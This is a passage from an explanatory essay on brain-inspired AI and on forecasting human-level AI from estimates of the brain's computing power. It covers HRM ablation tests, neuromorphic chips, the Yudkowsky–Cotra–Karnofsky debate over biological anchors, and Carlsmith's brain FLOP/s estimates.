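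If developers simply train a finished model on new material, it tends to get worse at what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. People add memories every day and consolidate them during sleep with little damage to the old ones. Fellous and colleagues suggest giving AI some connections that change quickly and others that change slowly. They also suggest adding signals that act like dopamine and other brain chemicals to control when the system learns.

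Terrence Sejnowski, one of the workshop's organisers, bases a more specific proposal on absence epilepsy. Children with this condition stop and stare for five to ten seconds while slow waves of activity sweep across the cortex, then pick up the conversation where they left it. Electrical activity circulating among neurons probably wouldn't survive these waves. Sejnowski suspects that temporary changes in synapses preserve the train of thought, and he wants to add similar fast-changing weights to language models. Developers already get some of the same benefit by letting a model write notes and read them later, although keeping notes about a job doesn't replace getting better at it through practice.

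Fellous and colleagues also hypothesise that general intelligence needs a body, though a body alone wouldn't be enough. They count a simulated body in a simulated world, as long as the system can sense its surroundings, act on them and sense the results. Acting lets a system test causes and effects that it could otherwise only read about. One participant, the neuroscientist Joe Paton, asks how a language model could understand the word "grasp" when it has never grasped anything.

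They also point out that every generally intelligent creature we know of has a body. This is weak evidence that intelligence requires one, since all of those creatures are made of cells too. The participants also disagree about what a model can learn from text alone. According to the report's introduction, language models seem to have an internal model of the world, while the neurobiologist Michael Stryker says that they have none. If a body is necessary, simulating it may take much less computing power than simulating the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a complete human body, muscles included, would take about 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

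Some of the disagreement is about what people are trying to build. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the workshop, distinguishes systems that can do most economically valuable work from human-like minds that learn continually and pursue their own goals. He expects today's methods to produce something like the first, a computer that people can ask anything and that acts through software tools. He predicts that the first human-like systems will appear by the mid-2030s and won't be language models. Human-level AI doesn't need its own goals to do people's tasks, but those tasks include learning an unfamiliar job over several months, so it would need some way to do that.

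### A child's words and a model's

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, says in the same report that children learn language from a handful of examples while language models need essentially the whole internet. The gap is large, although "a handful" is an exaggeration. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, use an estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or between 130,000 and 470,000 times as many as a child hears by the age of 12.

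A child gets more than words, of course. By Moravec's figures for the retina, the two eyes of a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours have sent the brain

2 × 10^6 fibres × 10 per second × 5.8×10^7 seconds ≈ 10^15 reports,

or more than 70 for every token in Llama's training data. Most of them repeat what the neighbouring fibres have just reported, so one of them is worth much less than a word. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk, which means that sight can't explain the whole gap.

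Another part of the explanation may be what evolution builds into babies, as Cotra suggested. Minai likewise argues that language models use so much data because they start with so few assumptions. But the genome is far too small to store a large body of knowledge, so evolution more likely supplied compact rules for growing a brain that learns certain things easily. Fellous and colleagues suggest that AI researchers look for such rules and use them to grow a network with a useful structure, instead of starting with random weights.

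The comparison also overstates the child's advantage a little, because Llama 3.1 learned several languages and a lot of law, chemistry and programming that no 12-year-old knows. Even so, the gap is good evidence that much more efficient ways of learning exist, though it doesn't rule out reaching human level the inefficient way. Whether that is possible depends on whether developers can get enough data, which is a bigger worry for robots than for programs that write.

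### Twenty watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts, while the processors that run AI, in Zador's comparison, demand thousands. Over 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, a brain uses

20 × 10^9 = 2×10^10 joules,

which is roughly 5,600 kilowatt-hours. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 31 million hours of processor time, on chips that draw up to 700 watts. That comes to around 22 million kilowatt-hours, nearly 4,000 times as much as the brain, before counting the cooling.

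But Meta had to train the model only once, and any number of copies can use the result, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. Once trained, a model can also use less energy than a brain on a short task. Google reported in 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, and many people would need longer than that to write the reply. Tasks that take a model hours use far more.

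Fellous and colleagues attribute much of the brain's energy efficiency to its layout. Brains store information and compute with it in the same place, while ordinary computers spend a lot of their energy moving data between memory and processor. Most neurons are also inactive most of the time. Engineers have good reason to imitate both features to make AI cheaper to run, but a machine that uses a thousand times as much electricity as a brain can still be as intelligent.

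### What counts as brain-like

Nearly all of today's large language models use a design called the transformer, which researchers didn't get from studying the cortex. A team at Google introduced it in 2017 for translating text, and it was attractive partly because it ran efficiently on chips that do many calculations at once. Its main component, attention, calculates how much each word should influence the interpretation of every other word. Fellous and colleagues compare this to the way nearby circuits in the cortex adjust a neuron's response according to what surrounds an object, but they call the transformer's version rather abstract.

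Zador sees the history of AI as researchers borrowing ideas from neuroscience, "squinting", and turning them into algorithms. That description fits artificial neurons, image-recognition networks with layers modeled on the visual system, and learning from rewards. In each case, though, researchers took one principle and threw away almost all of the biology. Tobi Delbruck, who has worked on brain-inspired electronics for decades, writes in the workshop report that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back" while ordinary digital chips kept improving.

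Some features of the brain probably solve problems that engineers don't have. A signal in a fast nerve fibre takes about a millisecond to cross the brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that light covers 300 kilometres in that time. An arrangement that suits such slow signals may be pointless in a computer. Spikes may be rare because they use energy, rather than because rarity helps the brain think. People who want to copy a feature therefore have to say what it contributes. Fellous and colleagues likewise ask for concrete hypotheses about why a brain structure is useful before anyone imitates it.

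Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, distinguish three ways a model can resemble a brain: similar behaviour, similar internal activity and biologically realistic parts. To test internal activity, they would show the same images to several animals and measure how much brain activity differs between them. A model would pass if its activity differed from the animals' by no more than that.

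By this standard, some models are already very brain-like. In an area of the monkey visual system that responds to objects, models predict neural activity about 90% as well as one animal's brain predicts another's, and they do nearly as well in the mouse visual cortex. They fall far short of that in part of the monkey's frontal cortex and in human hearing. According to Feather and colleagues, the largest improvements came from advances in AI, such as deeper networks and better training on photographs. Networks with spiking neurons have more realistic parts but often do worse at predicting neural responses or behaviour, although some networks with biologically inspired components came closer to human behaviour or neural activity. In vision, at least, training a network on a task like the brain's has done more to make it resemble a brain than building it from brain-like parts.

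### Taking a brain-inspired system apart

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) allows a more direct test of whether a brain-like feature helps. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI company in Singapore, published it in June 2025. They were inspired by how different parts of the brain work at different speeds. HRM has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, and the two take turns updating a shared internal state.

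HRM has only 27 million parameters, but Wang and colleagues reported that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in this test shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The team used only about 1,000 training tasks, and much larger models had scored lower.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM independently and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on puzzles that weren't available online, which the testers considered impressive for its size. It scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

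The testers then changed one component at a time. When they replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's, although nobody had tuned the transformer. HRM also does more computing than a transformer with the same number of parameters, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

Much more of the score came from revision, which the original paper had said little about. HRM feeds its answer back into itself up to 16 times to try to improve it. One round of revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from revising during training. A model trained with many rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained without revision, even when both got only a single pass at the test.

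HRM is also less general than its score suggests. When it answers, it sees the new grid and a label identifying the puzzle, but not the puzzle's worked examples. It has to learn during training which rule goes with which label, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose label is new to it. When the testers trained it solely on examples from the puzzles it would later face, its score fell only from 41% to 31%.

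Later work supports the same conclusion. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which keeps the repeated revision but replaces the two modules with a single network. It has about 7 million parameters, roughly a quarter as many as HRM, and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Like HRM, it depends on labels. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that it got nothing right when given a blank or random label, and that voting among 1,000 attempts accounted for almost 11 points of its score. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (January 2026) described HRM as one module applied repeatedly, because earlier tests had shown that the split wasn't the main reason for its performance. The paper's improved version of HRM solved 96.9% of a set of extremely hard Sudoku puzzles, up from 54.5%.

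A supporter of brain-inspired AI could answer that the repeated revision is the brain-like part, because the brain is full of feedback and Fellous and colleagues complain that most AI models have too little. But an earlier variant of the transformer already had a similar loop. If any feature that works can be called brain-like afterwards, the brain isn't much of a guide to designing AI. Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories similarly complains in the workshop report that people have long been able to find some justification in the brain for their "toy ideas" about cognition. He thinks better brain data will now let researchers discard the bad ones.

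The HRM tests are strong evidence against one brain-inspired feature in one small system. They don't show what would happen if somebody copied a brain's actual wiring, because HRM wasn't designed to do that.

### Spiking networks and neuromorphic chips

An ordinary artificial neuron outputs a number every time the network runs. A spiking neuron imitates real neurons by sending a signal only when its inputs push it past a threshold. A suitable chip does almost no work for a neuron that isn't firing, so spiking networks could in principle save a lot of energy.

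Spiking networks are harder to train. The usual method calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the result, but a spiking neuron fires only when its input reaches a threshold, so a slight change usually has no effect unless the input is already close to that threshold. Researchers get round this by treating the threshold as a smooth slope during training. They have built spiking versions of the transformer this way, but a survey by Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) still lists combining spikes with large general-purpose models as an open challenge.

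Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain, usually by keeping memory next to the circuits that compute and by working only when a signal arrives. One of the largest systems, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. At that maximum, it uses roughly 10,000 times as much power per neuron as a human brain, although its neurons are far simpler than real ones.

According to Fellous and colleagues, neuromorphic chips remain limited to small recognition tasks, mainly because of their memory. The chips use fast memory that can be placed beside the circuits, but it costs more than 20 times as much per bit as ordinary computer memory. Large language models have billions of weights, so storing them this way would take too much space and money. Ordinary memory works best when the chip reads it in a predictable order, but spikes arrive unpredictably. Fellous and colleagues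 therefore think that updating a network one layer at a time, as standard systems do, may remain the best compromise.

Brain-inspired hardware has done better in sensors. Some cameras imitate the retina by sending only the changes in a scene, so a robot doesn't have to keep processing the same background. Delbruck expects phones and robots over the next few years to adopt more techniques like this that reduce processing, without adopting the rest of the brain's design.

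Spiking networks may have performed poorly as much because of the available hardware as because of the idea itself. Standard networks suit the graphics processors that are already mass-produced, and those processors are inefficient when most of a network is silent. Jason Eshraghian, an engineer at the workshop, worries that good theories of learning get lost simply because they don't fit these chips. The workshop's wish list includes a neuromorphic copy of a fully mapped mouse brain within five years, but puts a human one more than 20 years away.

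## The case that brain comparisons are a poor guide

You can accept that a computer could think, and that more computing power helps, and still doubt that anybody can get a date out of a fact about brains. Yudkowsky took this position when he rejected Cotra's forecast. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, wrote out his case as a series of imagined conversations: with Moravec in 1988, with an unnamed person on the internet in about 2006, and with Open Philanthropy in 2020. He gives all of them much the same answer. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which for this argument means about the same as human-level AI.)

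### Three quantities and one graph

Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date of AGI depends on how much computing people can buy, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph of the computing people can buy, but nobody has one of knowledge about building minds. Almost nothing is known about the computing a mind takes, except that it falls as knowledge grows. AGI becomes possible when the rising supply of computing meets this falling requirement. The brain gives at most one point on the graph of computing required, and that point reflects evolution's methods rather than an engineer's.

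Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law, according to which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, you couldn't get a date from it without knowing today's minimum. Suppose somebody guesses that the minimum is 200 and that the smartest people alive have an IQ of 190. They would calculate that those people could destroy the world in 15 years, but the answer would be worthless because the 200 was made up. Yudkowsky thinks the brain's computing power is a similarly baseless number in Moravec's and Cotra's forecasts. That is a bit unfair to them, since a brain is at least a working example of the human-level thinking they want to predict.

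### How brains and computers spend their operations

A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that a brain recognises something at a glance in no more than about 100 sequential steps, with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. A computer chip performs billions of sequential steps a second. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing its operations in turn, but the reverse often fails because some steps need the results of earlier ones. Neurons are also noisy, so they need a lot of machinery to do exact arithmetic that a few transistors do easily. Yudkowsky concludes that a good enough designer could build a mind as capable as ours that uses fewer operations per second than a brain.

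He adds that brains use about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for their computation. This point is weaker, because a brain could waste energy on each operation without performing more operations than necessary.

Yudkowsky thinks the first human-level AI could use either more or less computing than a brain. He also thinks we can't say the two are equally likely, which we would need to do to justify putting the brain's figure in the middle of a forecast.

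Yudkowsky's best-known argument compares computing power to electricity. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. We know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that this comparison is useless. Yudkowsky thinks comparing computing power looks more useful only because we know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computing.

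Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, answered that he would be interested in a forecast based on electrical power if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it had begun to do what insects do at about the power an insect uses, and if nobody had a better measure. He thinks computing roughly meets these conditions and electrical power meets none of them. He also sees more reason to expect scientists to use operations about as efficiently as the brain does than to expect them to match its energy efficiency. The 20-watt example shows that a machine needn't use the same amount of power as a brain, but it can't settle whether computing is a better guide than electricity, which is an empirical question.

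### The same mistake, corrected repeatedly

Yudkowsky also argues from the history of these forecasts. In his telling, Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) put the brain at 10^13 operations per second and expected AGI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. Someone on the internet later argued that the relevant quantity was all the computing evolution did to produce brains, about 10^43 operations. Cotra instead counted the computing needed to train a brain-sized network. Each forecaster corrected the previous one's error and thought the new forecast deserved a fresh hearing, but Yudkowsky objects that they all still assumed engineers would use roughly as much computing as biology did.

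The record of failed forecasts is thin. In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Christiano objected that it misreads Moravec. *Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach the necessary speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030, and Christiano took the forecast for AI itself to lie somewhere between those years. The evolution estimate gave no date that could prove wrong. In 2021, Cotra's median date was still three decades away. So the argument depends mostly on Yudkowsky's account of what is wrong with the method and only a little on the failed forecasts.

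He finds those three decades suspicious too. The writer Charles Platt had observed long before that people always seem to forecast AI about 30 years ahead, and in 2020 Cotra's median was around 2050. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit Platt's rule loosely, and that his own median was 40 years away while colleagues who used the same report had medians of 15 years or less. He added that if AI does arrive by about 2060, "a few decades" was a good forecast for most of the time people were making it.

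Yudkowsky includes himself in the history. As a teenager in 1999, he called 2020 the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to take off. He also had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" at a science fiction convention.

### Methods nobody has invented yet

In 1988 people wrote a chess program and then ran it, so Moravec could not have known that developers would later use millions of times as much computing to train a system as to run it once. As late as 2007, a winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged the answers of 107 separate models. Yudkowsky explains that there was then no standard way to turn far more computing into far better results. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, changed that. He expected at least one more change of this size if AGI took until 2040. In that case, Cotra's figures for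 network size and training examples might describe things the first AGI doesn't have.

Cotra did allow for better methods by assuming that they would halve the computing needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied this assumption to the past, where it implies that methods became only about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using 2006 methods should then have been able to build a program that played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program. He thought this absurd, since researchers in 2006 could barely train a network with a dozen layers. He admitted that he couldn't guess how Open Philanthropy would reply.

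Chess tests that Christiano commissioned help to explain the disagreement. He reported in the same comments that modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost well over a thousandfold. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard, but software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs basically can't play that well however much computing they get. A halving time like Cotra's measures how quickly the computing needed for an old result falls. Human-level AI would be a new result, so Yudkowsky's objection has some force here.

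### Expecting AI sooner anyway

Yudkowsky insisted both that nobody can know how much computing AGI takes and that Cotra's date for it was too late. Both claims can hold because developers keep looking for methods that need less computing, and if the methods of 2020 would have needed until 2050, they had 30 years to find one. Astral Codex Ten summarizes the argument as saying that either deep learning reaches AGI quickly or somebody replaces it before it could get there slowly.

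Yudkowsky offered a version of his argument for readers who insisted on biological anchors. In 1960, the known way to build AGI with the least computation might have been to rerun evolution, which would take 10^43 operations. Cotra's estimate was about ten orders of magnitude lower because of gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. On this argument, more knowledge should keep lowering the requirement towards the computation needed to run one brain. Yudkowsky didn't believe the argument himself. He called it a way of making mostly the same errors and getting a slightly better answer.

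Yudkowsky's imagined opponent from Open Philanthropy then objected that Cotra's estimate is predictably too late only if her route to AGI would work with roughly the computing power she estimated, so that new discoveries could only bring the date forward. But Yudkowsky thought her route would probably fail, because he suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. If so, AGI could arrive either before or after her date. He conceded that there was "some justice" in this and separated two claims. He argued that the biological estimate is very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, and that, on his own view of AI, Cotra's dates are too late.

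These two positions are consistent. Yudkowsky can hold that brain comparisons tell us nothing about when AI will reach human-level thinking and also believe, on other evidence, that a forecast based on them is too late. But the second belief then depends on that other evidence, and he described very little of it. He declined to name a median year because he thought doing so was harmful, though he allowed that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. The either/or argument isn't enough on its own, because deep learning could stall and its replacement could take a long time to find.

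In his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky summarized his reply to Cotra as admitting that neither of them knew and giving a direction of error to anyone who demanded one. A commenter thought this summary was too modest. In 2017, Yudkowsky had bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030.

### One or two numbers under a long report

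The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a more technical objection, that Cotra's elaborate model amounted to little more than an assumption that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, would continue. The model gives a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if hardware improves as much as she expected. The chance falls to 52% if hardware improves only about a thousandfold, and to 34% if it doesn't improve at all.

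Astral Codex Ten questions the objection because every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth first. That comparison is too generous to the model, because its forecast date depends partly on how fast hardware improves and not on meteors. Still, the drop from 78% to 34% requires hardware to change by about seven powers of ten, or roughly six percentage points for each power of ten. Because the model's estimates are spread so widely, a small error in one input can't change the result very much.

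Nostalgebraist's aside about better methods may be the stronger point. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on how fast methods improve and had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on one paper, in which Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months. She then slowed the rate down, partly because researchers could optimise directly for that test and can't yet do so for transformative AI. The choice has large effects. Over 30 years,

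halving every 16 months: 2^22.5 ≈ 6 million times less computing,

halving every 2.5 years: 2^12 ≈ 4,000 times less.

The two differ by a factor of about 1,400, although Cotra's limits on total progress would shrink the gap. She acknowledged that this input was weak and invited readers to enter their own. But Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the model uses a single fixed number for each such rate, so its range of dates leaves out her uncertainty about those rates and is probably too narrow.

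### Mixing unlike anchors

Cotra's weighted mixture of anchors is a sensible way to express uncertainty about which anchor is roughly right, but less so if they might all be wrong for the same reason. Yudkowsky returns to his joke law to argue that combining five estimates of the smartest person's IQ with three estimates of the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world would still produce nonsense, even with wide margins of error. He thought the alternative calculations would mainly make readers trust the report more. One commenter on his dialogue, who otherwise defended hardware-based forecasts, agreed that most of the anchors had little basis in engineering and that most readers would just take the default median.

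According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast dates. This could mean that the forecast is robust, or that the other anchors made it look more thorough without adding much information.

A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* thought it was useful to do such a calculation privately, but a mistake to publish an estimate with so many caveats. The commenter had faced a more mundane version of the problem in 2015, when estimating the market for carbon fibre in cars, and had more than once decided not to publish a number.

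Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that people unsure of their own view should move towards Cotra's median of 2050 out of humility. He argues that no date is neutral, so anyone who does this is still adopting somebody's opinion. For example, a very spread-out forecast with a median 50,000 years away gives a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years, which is a confident prediction even though the forecast sounds humble.

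### Bounds instead of dates

The main reply is that Cotra's method was never meant to pick out a year. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, grants most of the criticisms. He thinks it almost certain that nobody will build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra priced, and that computing probably isn't the only obstacle. A climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature, while Cotra's leaves out things that will obviously matter. He uses it to judge which probabilities are hard to defend:

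| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

The argument for 2060 is that by then developers will be able to afford roughly the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and will have had 40 years to work on everything else. Anyone who puts the chance below 25% has to explain what would still be in the way. Karnofsky says he would feel "mild surprise" if there were no AI by 2060. He would normally translate that into a probability of 60% or 65%, but he lowered it because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

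Cotra had already addressed a possible change of method in her report, in a passage Karnofsky quotes at length. She estimated when one particular route would become affordable. Her probabilities may be too low, because somebody might well find a cheaper route first, or too high, because the need for suitable data, testing and regulation might cause delays even when the computing is affordable. She expected the delays to matter more in the 2020s and the unknown routes to matter more by the 2070s, and thought it reasonable to treat the result as a rough central estimate. She had no way to calculate how much a change of method would matter, so she relied on judgement.

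Treating the estimate as an upper bound also assumes that Cotra's route will eventually work. Yudkowsky called that claim tentative and probably false, while Karnofsky later called a slightly modified version "tentative and probably true". Even the evolution anchor, which looks like the safest upper bound, isn't guaranteed to hold. *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* points out that we don't know how to specify a set of possible designs that includes one capable of AGI and that a computer could search efficiently. Without such a set, we couldn't set up the search, even with as much computing power as evolution used.

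### Why hardware might deserve the attention

The researcher Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on computing in the most upvoted comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue. Over the history of AI, the computing available grew by many powers of ten, while human effort grew by only a few. Shulman attributed more of the past progress to growth in hardware than to growth in human effort. He argued that forecasters should consider computing, labour and time, but focus most on the input that changes most. Spending on AI was rising so fast, he thought, that within a decade or so developers would close much of the gap between the computing they had and an amount that should be more than enough. He therefore thought the chance of success per year ought to be high during that period and lower if growth later stalled.

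Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, replied that a steady amount of labour can keep producing better algorithms because research accumulates. She asked whether ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Shulman pointed to experiments that run old and new software on old and new hardware. He said that hardware tends to account for more of the gains in these experiments, particularly if you credit it with the software that people could develop only because they had the hardware. But even if Shulman is right about computing, his argument doesn't show how much is enough, or that the brain is the right threshold.

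Defenders also ask what else a forecaster is supposed to do. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2025 post, one commenter called forecasts of this kind bad but better than every other method people have tried. He thought they were better than guessing by intuition how far away AGI is, and that they had usefully changed the minds of people who assumed it was too remote to think about. Another commenter answered that the best available argument can still be too weak to change your mind much. Yudkowsky's alternative is to say "I don't know" and to make plans that would work with two years' warning or less. That is decent advice for planning, but it doesn't tell you whether to start a ten-year project, because that decision depends on an assumption, even if unstated, about when AGI will arrive.

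### A hundredfold in either direction

The central dispute is over how efficiently software will use computing power compared with the brain. Karnofsky understood Yudkowsky to expect AGI to be well over 100 times as efficient as a brain, and said he wouldn't bet on that happening in the coming decades.

Suppose Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain is exactly right, and ask when $1,000 will buy enough processing power to run a human-level system. At the price of a V100 in 2020, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the missing factor of 100 takes

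log₂(100) × 2.5 ≈ 6.6 × 2.5 ≈ 17 years,

which gives 2037, provided that the software is exactly as efficient as the brain. The last column of the table supposes that better methods also halve the requirement every two and a half years.

| Efficiency of 2020's best software | FLOP/s needed in 2020 | Date if only hardware improves | Date if methods improve too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the brain's | 10^13 | 2020 | 2020 |
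| Equal to the brain's | 10^15 | 2037 | 2028 |
| A hundredth of the brain's | 10^17 | 2053 | 2037 |

Even if an estimate of the brain's computing power were exactly right, the predicted dates for matching it could be 33 years apart, assuming that only hardware improves. Someone would also still have to find a program that can use that computing power to think at a human level.

The faster effective compute grows, the less the efficiency affects the date. Spending on the largest training runs is also rising. If it doubles every two years, as Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, and a hundredfold error in the training requirement moves the date by only five years. This is the best argument for the anchors, and Moravec and Kurzweil also relied on it.

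Yudkowsky sees no reason to stop at a factor of a hundred. He imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AGI on a home computer from 1995. The factor of ten billion that he credits to gradient descent would equal about 26 years of progress even at the faster rate, but that factor is the gap between two untested estimates. A new method could also deliver much of its gain at once, which a steady halving time can't represent.

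Whether a hundredfold margin of error is large or small depends on how close engineers usually come to matching nature. Open Philanthropy had compared some natural and human-made devices, and the defender in the 2025 discussion thought the method "kinda sorta works" where we know the answer. But he described the support for it, an eight-page document, as very small and fragile. He wanted more examples, a fixed rule for choosing what to measure, and a check that the gap between nature and engineering stays similar from decade to decade.

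### What each side would have to concede

If Yudkowsky is right, Karnofsky has to give up his bounds as well as any central date. His minimums of 10% for 2036 and 25% for 2060 would rest only on impressions of how AI research is going, and measuring the brain's computing power exactly wouldn't improve them. Cotra would have to accept that her estimate of the computing power needed could be off by so many powers of ten, in an unpredictable direction, that her forecast should hardly change the mind of someone who had never thought about the subject.

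If Cotra and Karnofsky are right, Yudkowsky has to concede that a crude estimate from biology can be better than none, even for a machine that works nothing like a brain. He would have to give Moravec some credit for the same reason. He could still expect AI well before 2050, but he would need to explain why software will become efficient enough by then, or why so little computing is needed in the first place.

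## How much computing the brain does

Cotra based her forecast on a figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain from Carlsmith's 2020 report. Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how much processing power would be enough to do any cognitive task the human brain can do, given the right software. He warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

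He used four methods, one of them in several versions:

| Method | What it starts from | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | The signals that brain cells send each other | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's figure for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Programs that classify images | 10^13 to 3×10^17 |
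| Limit | The brain's energy supply and a law of physics | At most 7×10^21 |
| Communication | How fast the brain moves information around | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3×10^17 |

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method the most weight. The method assumes that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

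Most of the signals are spikes arriving at synapses. At the low end, Carlsmith assumes 10^14 synapses, one spike every ten seconds at each, and 1 FLOP per spike:

10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s.

At the high end, he assumes ten times as many synapses, one spike a second and 100 FLOP per spike:

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

The figure of 1 FLOP is for a single addition. When a spike arrives, the computer adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The addition doesn't have to be very precise. One study found that the strength of a synapse carries at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, whereas an ordinary FLOP uses 32 bits. The figure of 100 FLOP leaves room for complications. For example, ions keep flowing into the receiving cell for some milliseconds after a spike arrives, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40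 FLOP to reproduce how that flow rises and fades.

The model also has to work out when each neuron fires. This looks cheap, because a brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. But simulations usually recalculate a neuron's voltage every millisecond or so, whereas the average synapse receives a spike once a second at most, so the two costs come out about the same. A simple neuron model by Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, which for the whole brain gives

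13 × 1,000 × 10^11 ≈ 10^15 FLOP/s.

The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP to simulate one neuron for a tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks the model is more detailed than necessary to reproduce what the brain can do, and he has the impression that many computational neuroscientists would agree.

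The computing needed for learning is harder to estimate because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. The simplest rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on both sides, and take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. If the brain uses something like gradient descent, learning would roughly double the computing. Slow changes need almost no computing by comparison. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks. Carlsmith concludes that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike is probably enough for learning too. Strictly, he should then add up three estimates of the same size, but he considers the inputs too rough for a factor of three to matter.

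Carlsmith adds nothing to his total for the brain's other signals. Most of them are slow or affect whole groups of cells at once. For example, a neuron may need to fire about 400 times to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a signalling molecule that spreads through the surrounding tissue. The electrical junctions between neurons are harder to leave out because they are fast, and a simulation may have to update them at every time step. With millisecond steps, they would dominate the total unless they were about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses. Carlsmith omits them mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat them as minor, which is a fairly weak reason.

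He also lists nine earlier estimates, published between 1989 and 2017, that multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate. They range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. Because they share a method and differ mostly in the numbers people put in, they provide less support than nine independent estimates would. If counting spikes at synapses is a mistake, all nine are wrong. Several also use firing rates far higher than a brain's energy supply allows.

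### Choosing what to count

Carlsmith charges for a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, whether or not anything has happened there. With steps of a millisecond and 1 FLOP per step, the total becomes

10^14 to 10^15 × 1,000 = 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s,

which is already at or above the top of his range before anyone adds a complication. Some neurons may need finer steps still. Cells in an owl's auditory system can detect differences in timing of less than ten millionths of a second.

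Modelling every neuron may be wasteful. Recordings suggest that the activity of networks of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. Single neurons are unreliable, so the brain may use many of them to represent one quantity that a computer could store once.

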